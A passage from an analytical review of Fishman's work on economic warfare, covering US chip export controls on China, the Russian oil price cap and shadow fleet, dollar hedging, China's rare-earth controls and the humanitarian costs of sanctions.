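Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the controls and made it a goal of the Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, so the controls at most sped up that effort. Huawei's recovery is also weak evidence about AI chips, because the company earns most of its money from other products. Its AI chip production is growing impressively fast, but from a very low base. McGuire calculated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia's expected output. If Huawei doubled production every year from 600,000 in 2026, reaching that number would take more than eight years, assuming that Nvidia's output did not grow and neither company's chips improved. Better Huawei chips would shorten the time, and China does not need to match a company that supplies the whole world, but the gap is still too large to close in one or two good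 years.

The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence than either side's forecasts. They have rented American chips in foreign data centres, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to senators in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Chinese companies would have little reason to obtain computing power in these ways if they had enough good chips at home.

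In November 2026, within a year of approving the H200, the administration tightened controls again by restricting chip rental. The Commerce Department's new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control agency, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.)

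Congress wants to go further. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), one bill would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking machines with America's. Negotiators have softened its terms, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. Faisal also reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

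Under the MATCH Act, Washington would replace the negotiation of 2023 with a deadline. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed Dutch opposition to the bill, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of a Politico report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," said the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič. The Dutch also have a large commercial interest in opposing the bill, since ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year. The bill might close a real gap in the controls, but it would also give European companies a reason to design American parts out of their machines, and Washington's power over these companies comes partly from those parts.

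### Why Washington wanted Russian oil to keep flowing

The United States wanted China to have fewer chips, but it wanted Russia to sell as much oil as before and earn less from it. Russia was the world's second-largest oil exporter, and in 2022 the Biden administration was already worried about inflation. An embargo might even have made Russia richer by raising the price of oil. If, hypothetically, exports fell by a quarter and the price rose by half, Russia's revenue would rise by 12.5 per cent.

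In April 2022 American officials considered capping the price of Russian oil through secondary sanctions, so that any foreign company paying more than a set amount would lose access to dollars. They put the idea aside because European governments dislike such threats against their firms. In May Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a European embargo on Russian oil and a ban on European services for ships carrying it anywhere in the world. The services ban alarmed American officials more than the embargo because it could have kept Russian oil from India and China too, since tanker insurance was concentrated in London and many of the ships were Greek-owned.

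The Americans asked the Europeans to reconsider and, when that failed, proposed an exception that became the oil price cap. Western firms could ship and insure Russian oil bound for other countries if the buyer paid no more than a fixed price. The trader confirmed the price in writing to the shipowner, who passed the assurance to the insurer. A firm that found a higher price had to refuse the cargo. As with Iran, governments relied on private companies to enforce the policy, but this time the companies often could not see the price they were asked to check.

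### How governments chose $60

Oil was selling for about $80 a barrel, and officials estimated Russia's production cost at around $30. Poland, the Baltic states and Ukraine wanted a price cap close to that cost. Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which have large shipping industries, wanted one above $70. The table shows what was at stake for Russia on each barrel.

| Price Russia receives | Margin over a $30 cost | Loss of margin |
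|---|---|---|
| $80 (no cap) | $50 | none |
| $70 | $40 | 20 per cent |
| $60 | $30 | 40 per cent |
| $30 | $0 | 100 per cent |

A cap of $60 a barrel would cut Russia's profit by two-fifths but still leave it $30 on every barrel it sold. At $30, it would have had no financial reason to export. American officials worried that Putin might stop sales even at a profitable price, out of anger at a cap he found insulting. The governments settled on $60 two days before the ban took effect on 5 December, after an American official called Warsaw.

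The table overstates the damage in one respect. Buyers were already demanding large discounts on Russian crude, so Russia was not receiving $80. The cap was close to the price it was getting, which helps explain why Russia kept exporting.

According to Fishman's figures, by mid-2023 Russian oil sold for about $30 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark, and Russia's oil revenue was about half that of a year earlier. The officials he describes had reason to be pleased, since the world had avoided an oil shock. But Brent had also fallen by about a third over that year, which would account for more than half of the drop in revenue. Europe's embargo explains part of the discount too, because Russia had to find new customers much farther away. The price cap probably cost Russia money in its first months, but much less than the halving of revenue suggests.

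### The shadow fleet

A tanker that uses no Western services does not have to respect the price cap. Russia gathered a "shadow fleet" of tankers, many of them old, with obscure owners and insurance from outside the G7. The crews switch off tracking devices or broadcast false positions, and transfer oil from ship to ship at sea. Buying and running the fleet reduces Russia's profits, but Russia can reuse the ships for later cargoes.

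The EU changed the cap in July 2025. *EU's new Russia sanctions aim for more effective oil price cap* (Reuters, 2025) describes the $60 cap as largely ineffective and reports, citing diplomats, that the new cap would be 15 per cent below the average market price of Russian crude. The United States did not join the reduction. By 2026 the formula had lowered the European cap to $44.10, which implies an average price of about $52.

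Then Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and oil prices rose. The formula would have raised the cap too, allowing Western firms to help Russia profit from the crisis. Officials discussed figures as high as $75, according to CE Report's *Brussels prepares 21st sanctions package*. In July 2026 the EU froze the cap at $44.10 for a year, according to White & Case's *EU adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia*. A cap far below the market price makes the shadow fleet more profitable to use, even though such a cap looks severe.

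Europe has meanwhile targeted the ships themselves. In July it banned another 41 from its ports and services, on top of 632 already listed, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). Schuler's *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* (2026) reported that in November it added shipowners, managers and insurers to its sanctions. Von der Leyen also proposed a complete ban on maritime services for Russian oil tankers, similar to the plan that Washington had talked her out of in 2022. The proposal had stalled by August, according to Euronews' *How the EU's maritime services ban ended in limbo* (2026).

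Tankers under sanctions still carry most of Russia's seaborne oil. In October 2026 they carried 60 per cent of it, and tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries carried 37 per cent. *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) also found that Russia had begun to run more of the trade openly. Over the previous year, the number of shadow tankers flying the Russian flag rose from 20 to 62, and their share of the Russian oil delivered by the shadow fleet rose from 6 to 47 per cent. The number of ships under false flags fell from 112 to 40.

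Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil fuels that month, the most since December 2022. Revenue from crude rose 19 per cent from September while volume rose only 6 per cent, so most of the increase came from higher prices. Wickenden estimates that a $30 cap, with lower caps on refined products and full enforcement, would have cut seaborne oil revenue by a quarter, or €3.4 billion. This estimate may be the best argument that the policy failed because it was too timid and poorly enforced. But it assumes that Russia would keep selling at a price that, on 2022 figures, would leave it no profit.

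The European Commission insists that pressure is building elsewhere, noting that Russia's economy shrank by 0.2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and that the government has used more than two-thirds of the liquid assets in its sovereign wealth fund. Both suggest strain, but neither shows how much of it comes from the oil price cap rather than the cost of the war.

Russia's sales of refined products have suffered more than its crude sales, and Ukrainian drones have visibly contributed. Tuapse, once the country's fourth-largest port for refined products, has loaded none since August after months of attacks. The American government still wants Russian fuel on the market. In October Trump announced an agreement with Putin to send more than 300,000 tonnes of Russian diesel to American and other buyers, although none of it reached an American port that month.

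## Overuse, retaliation and the limits of economic pressure

Russia bought old tankers to evade the oil price cap, and China is expanding its own chip industry because it cannot freely buy from abroad. Fishman sees reactions like these as signs of a larger problem, which he calls the impossible trinity: countries can have only two of economic interdependence, economic security and geopolitical competition at once.

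### Two out of three

During the Cold War, the West and the Soviet Union were rivals but traded little, so neither feared that the other would cut off something vital. In the 1990s, that rivalry faded. American companies came to rely on just-in-time deliveries from China and Europeans bought cheap Russian gas because, as Fishman told Folkman, nobody expected a friend to cut them off. Rivalry has since returned while trade has continued, and countries no longer feel secure. Fishman thinks voters and governments won't put up with that for long and expects them to give up much of their interdependence over the next decade.

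The name comes from economics, where the impossible trinity is a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent interest rate. A country cannot have all three because if it cuts its interest rate below the world's, money flows out until the government either abandons the fixed exchange rate or blocks the outflow. Fishman's version has no comparable mechanism, and all three of its terms are matters of degree. For example, Western Europe bought Soviet gas during the Cold War, and in 1973 an Arab oil embargo shook Western economies that depended little on the Soviet bloc.

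Fishman's later writing also points to a looser reading of the trinity. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Fishman (2026) recalls that the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China in January 2020. Beijing held back supplies and shortages followed, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. He concludes that masks were never a chokepoint. If only a few dependencies are dangerous, a country can reduce those and keep most of its trade with a rival. The trinity describes a real pressure on governments, but it does not prove that they must give up one of its three elements.

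This explanation also fits recent years better than earlier ones. Fishman writes in *The Age of Economic Warfare*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that governments more than tripled the number of new trade restrictions between 2019 and 2024. But American officials developed their financial weapons against North Korea and Iran, at a time when Washington still hoped for good relations with Moscow and Beijing.

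### How hedging weakens a chokepoint

When Washington cuts one country off from the dollar, others see what could happen to them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a payment system would cost a country $1 billion a year and save it $25 billion if it were cut off. The system is worth building only if the yearly risk of a cut-off is above 4 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 2 per cent will not build it. After watching Washington cut off a neighbour, it may raise its estimate to 6 per cent and start building, and a later cut-off would do $25 billion less damage.

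Fishman cites the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, who describe a "fragmentation doom loop". When one country leaves a shared market, the market becomes less valuable to the others, which can lead more of them to leave.

Russia started hedging after the sanctions of 2014. Its central bank moved reserves out of dollars into gold, renminbi and other currencies. The government created a bank card called Mir to replace Visa and Mastercard, set up its own financial messaging system and subsidised food production, as Jamie Martin recounts in the London Review of Books. These measures protected everyday payments inside Russia, but in 2022 the allies jointly froze the reserves that Moscow kept in other Western currencies. Gold stored in Moscow is safe from a freeze but hard to spend, because Russia must find a buyer willing to risk sanctions. Other central banks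 have also bought gold heavily since the freeze, but a rising gold price and fear of inflation also gave them reasons to buy.

Britain, France and Germany set up Instex in 2019 so that their companies could trade with Iran without using dollars. The three governments could not persuade firms to risk their access to the dollar by using it, and they closed it in 2023 after a single transaction.

China has built the most serious alternative. It launched the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in 2015 to clear payments in renminbi, and the system now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. China has since added a digital currency and mBridge, a platform on which central banks can pay each other directly. Fishman thinks Beijing wants insurance against a crisis and has no plan to replace the dollar worldwide. If so, how much these systems are used in normal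 times may understate how useful they would be to China in an emergency, though no emergency has yet tested them.

The dollar's share of central-bank reserves has fallen from roughly 70 per cent in the early 2000s to 57 per cent, while the euro has about 20 per cent. The decline has been slow, and part of it came before the heaviest sanctions. In the three years after the allies froze Russia's reserves, the dollar gained ground in international payments at the expense of the euro, pound and yen. Fishman argues that this happened because users thought the other currencies were just as likely to be used as weapons. High American interest rates may also have helped.

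These figures support the argument in the blog Naked Keynesianism that resisting the dollar is much easier than displacing it. The blog notes that China has become a great manufacturing power, but the United States still has no need to hold renminbi. Yet a country can escape coercion without displacing the dollar. China needs only enough trade outside the dollar system to survive a cut-off, so the dollar could remain dominant and still give Washington much less leverage over its most important rival.

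Fishman also worries about allies. European governments are funding "sovereign clouds" because four American companies hold more than 70 per cent of the world market for cloud computing, even though Washington has never used that position as a weapon. The European Central Bank is promoting a digital euro partly to protect Europe's sovereignty. Fishman thinks the euro could eventually be a bigger challenge to the dollar than the renminbi, because it is easier to convert and is backed by stable democracies. According to McGinnis, he also warns that weakening the rule of law in the United States or the independence of the Federal Reserve could harm the dollar more than China can.

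### Overuse and timidity

Fishman argues that the United States uses sanctions too often but was too timid in major crises. It imposes three times as many sanctions as any other country, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by Marketplace. Fishman says that each president this century has imposed them at roughly twice the rate of the one before, which would put Biden's rate at about eight times George W. Bush's. In the year before Fishman's Foreign Affairs essay, Trump sanctioned a Brazilian Supreme Court judge for prosecuting former president Jair Bolsonaro, the president of Colombia over alleged links to drug trafficking, and several judges of the International Criminal Court.

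Trump has also tried to use tariffs as though the American market were a chokepoint. On the podcast Keen On America, Fishman called this a mistake because the United States takes only 13 per cent of the world's imports. A country shut out of America could still sell to the countries that buy the other 87 per cent. Brazil and China exported less to the United States in 2025 but still set records for total exports. Canada cannot diversify so easily, but high tariffs on it would also hurt American drivers and carmakers. By December 2025 the average American tariff on Canadian goods was just 3.1 per cent.

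By contrast, officials held back against Russia. According to the summary of the book in The Strategist's *Bookshelf* (2025), the weak sanctions of 2014 confirmed Putin's belief that the West was weak. In 2022 Biden largely spared Russian oil, even though polls found most Americans willing to pay more for fuel to punish Moscow. He waited until his last ten days in office to impose full blocking sanctions on two of Russia's four largest oil companies and more than 180 tankers. Fishman told Spokane Public Radio's *What have U.S. sanctions on Russia achieved since the war in Ukraine* (2025) that by then inflation was under control and oil was plentiful.

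The two complaints are compatible because some sanctions can cost Americans more than others. Sanctioning a foreign judge costs American voters almost nothing, so presidents do it readily. Sanctioning a big oil exporter may raise the price of petrol, so they hesitate and then tighten the rules in small steps, which gives the target time to adapt. Fishman's comparison with antibiotics covers both errors, since doctors can breed resistance by prescribing the drugs for colds or by giving too low a dose for pneumonia.

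But using sanctions sparingly over minor matters would solve only part of the problem. The freeze on Russia's reserves served a major aim, and it probably alarmed other central banks more than dozens of small sanctions had. Fishman recommends acting with allies whenever possible, so that holding euros or yen looks no safer than holding dollars.

### Fishman's remedies

Fishman wants a permanent economic war department. He also wants universities to teach economic warfare and officials to decide what a measure is for before they impose it. He distinguishes between stigmatising a government, weakening it and coercing it into changing policy. He uses Taiwan to show why the choice matters. If Washington wants to deter a Chinese invasion by threatening sanctions, it should let China become more dependent on American technology and save the cut-off for a crisis. If it wants to make an invasion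 harder to carry out, it should restrict that technology now.

Trump's advisers have split along these lines over chips. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has favoured tighter controls, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has spoken of getting China "addicted" to American chips. Either policy could make sense, but switching between them supplies China with American chips while giving it a reason to develop its own.

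Fishman no longer trusts presidents to restrain themselves. He wants Congress to exempt more sectors from sanctions unless it votes otherwise, and to limit the president's power to sanction treaty allies. The second idea is more promising, because Congress might well stop a president from punishing Spain over military bases, as Trump threatened to do in March 2026. On Iran and chips, Congress has pushed for harsher measures than the White House wanted.

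His other main remedy is to build supply chains among allies. The allies would need only enough capacity outside China to break a monopoly and expand in an emergency, not enough to replace every Chinese product. He praises a Trump administration proposal under which the United States, the EU, Japan and other allies would set minimum prices for critical minerals, help finance mines and refineries, and buy from one another. The minimum prices would stop China from bankrupting new producers by flooding the market, but manufacturers would pay more for the minerals.

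### China's rare earths

In April 2025, two months after the book came out, China answered Trump's tariffs with export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. Within weeks Ford had temporarily shut a factory that makes its Explorer, and Raytheon was looking for new sources of a mineral it needs for Tomahawk missiles. Washington agreed to reduce its tariffs if China suspended the controls.

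In October, after the Commerce Department tightened its export rules, Beijing announced that it would require licences for products made anywhere in the world with rare earths processed in China. This requirement closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Washington withdrew its new rules and soon allowed sales of better AI chips to China.

The controls gave China great leverage at little cost. It earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024. The US Geological Survey estimates that losing 30 per cent of the supply of just one rare earth, neodymium, would cut American output by 2.2 per cent, or more than $600 billion. The actual loss would depend on stockpiles and on how quickly manufacturers found alternatives, but even a tenth of that estimate would be many times China's earnings from these exports.

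Adam Posen, an economist, argued in April 2025 that China has "escalation dominance", meaning that it can answer any American measure with a stronger one. Fishman disagrees, because he thinks the dollar, advanced chip technology and jet engines are much harder to replace than refined rare earths. He may be right about the long run, but a rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to start production, and even the Treasury Secretary's optimistic estimate for ending China's hold on rare earths is two years. In 2025 Washington gave way first, and Fishman himself blames its low tolerance for economic pain.

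The dispute remains unsettled. Trump and Xi met in May 2026 but did not agree on a concrete framework for tariffs or export controls, according to War on the Rocks. In October, withholding rare earths was still a likely form of Chinese reprisal. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, quotes a New Yorker article on the risk that China would do this if ASML stopped selling it older chipmaking machines. Ending those sales is one aim of the MATCH Act.

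### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Analysts had assumed that Iran would not close it, because doing so would take many mines and block Iran's own exports. In 2026 Iran instead attacked a few ships with cheap drones and missiles. Other shipping companies decided the route was too dangerous, while tankers carrying Iranian oil sailed through. Fishman compares this with American financial sanctions, since both work by frightening private firms.

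As petrol prices rose, the Trump administration lifted sanctions on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil and eased those on Russia. At an assumed $80 a barrel, the Iranian oil would be worth $11.2 billion, although Iran could probably have sold much of it to China at a discount anyway. Martin's conclusion that exclusion from the dollar "had lost its bite" goes too far, because the sanctions had badly damaged Iran for years. The waivers show that Washington would not keep up the pressure once it became expensive at home.

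After the April ceasefire, Iranian officials said they would keep control of traffic through the strait. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict-Driven Chokepoint Disruptions* (2026) described the closure as ongoing.

### Failure and civilian harm

Events like these best support Slobodian's view that economic warfare has left the United States arguably more isolated and vulnerable than ever. Russia is still fighting in Ukraine, the United States went to war with Iran after years of sanctions, and Huawei has recovered. China now uses export controls much like America's and has won concessions with them.

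Fishman concedes part of this, writing in 2026 that American advantages had eroded partly because Washington used them carelessly. But American sanctions did not create China's position in rare earths or Iran's on the Strait of Hormuz, and China was widely reported to have withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, long before the chip controls. Assessing Slobodian's verdict also requires considering what would have happened without sanctions. Iran might have had no reason to accept the 2015 deal, and Russia would have had more money and technology for its war.

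Fishman has a weaker defence on civilian harm. Slobodian argues, in Naked Keynesianism's summary, that sanctions often miss the ruling elite while restricting medicines and raising the cost of living for everyone else. A review published by Liberation, a British campaign group, says Fishman has no excuse for ignoring the evidence, and cites a study in the Lancet that associated American and European sanctions with 564,258 deaths a year. Sanctioned countries often suffer from war and bad government too, so it is hard to say how many of those deaths sanctions caused, but even a tenth would be more than 56,000 a year.

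In his Foreign Affairs essay, Fishman notes that American law already limits sanctions on food and medicine, and he accepts that even symbolic sanctions can cause humanitarian harm by driving banks out of poor countries. Legal exemptions help only if a bank will process the payment, and Chokepoints describes compliance officers refusing business that the rules allow. In Iran, hardship was part of how the sanctions worked. By Fishman's account, it helped elect Rouhani and brought the government to negotiate, so an explanation of the policy's success should also include the harm to ordinary Iranians.

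### The economic security dilemma

In October 2026, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose theory Fishman draws on, criticised the way governments think about chokepoints in a Foreign Affairs article with the political scientist Yeling Tan. They argue that policymakers look at the leverage they and their rivals have but forget to ask what happens when every country acquires more. Each country's attempt to protect itself makes others feel threatened, and they respond in kind, a pattern that scholars of war call the security dilemma.

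Fishman advises Washington to prepare stronger threats to deter Beijing. A serious problem with this advice is that China cannot be sure Washington would use them only in self-defence, and it has already faced American controls meant to slow its progress. Washington likewise cannot be sure that China would use its rare-earth licences only in self-defence.

Some of Fishman's remedies would worsen the dilemma less than others. A new rare-earth refinery in an allied country reduces China's leverage without giving the United States a new way to hurt China, whereas a ban on exporting chipmaking machines harms China directly. Governments could therefore put supply security ahead of new export controls. But Beijing might still see a large refinery-building programme as preparation for a confrontation, especially if Washington tightened its chip rules at the same time.

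### Three possible orders

Fishman has described three ways the world economy could develop. In "Globalization 2.0", governments would keep most of their trade and agree on limits to sanctions, tariffs and export controls, somewhat like the Geneva Conventions or an arms-control treaty. Of the three, this would address the security dilemma most directly, but he considers it the hardest to achieve because the United States and China would need an agreement they have failed to reach for years, and American presidents would have to accept unusual restraint.

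The great powers could instead use their leverage to strike whatever bilateral deals they can. Fishman thinks this is closest to Trump's approach. It may bring the United States good terms at first, but even Britain, Canada and Japan would then have reason to build payment systems that avoid the dollar. He also fears that countries unsure of their access to markets and resources would be more tempted to take them by force. He told Folkman that Trump's interest in Greenland's minerals had worried him from the start. Japan set a precedent in 1941, when it attacked Pearl Harbor as an American embargo tightened.

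Fishman favours a third order, in which the United States and its allies form a large bloc with its own supply chains. He points out that America's strongest decades of growth came during the Cold War, when the world was divided into blocs. But the Soviet Union was never as important to world trade as China is now, so in a similar split today many American allies would lose a major customer and supplier. They would also have to rely more heavily on Washington, which in January 2026 threatened European allies with tariffs unless Denmark sold it Greenland.
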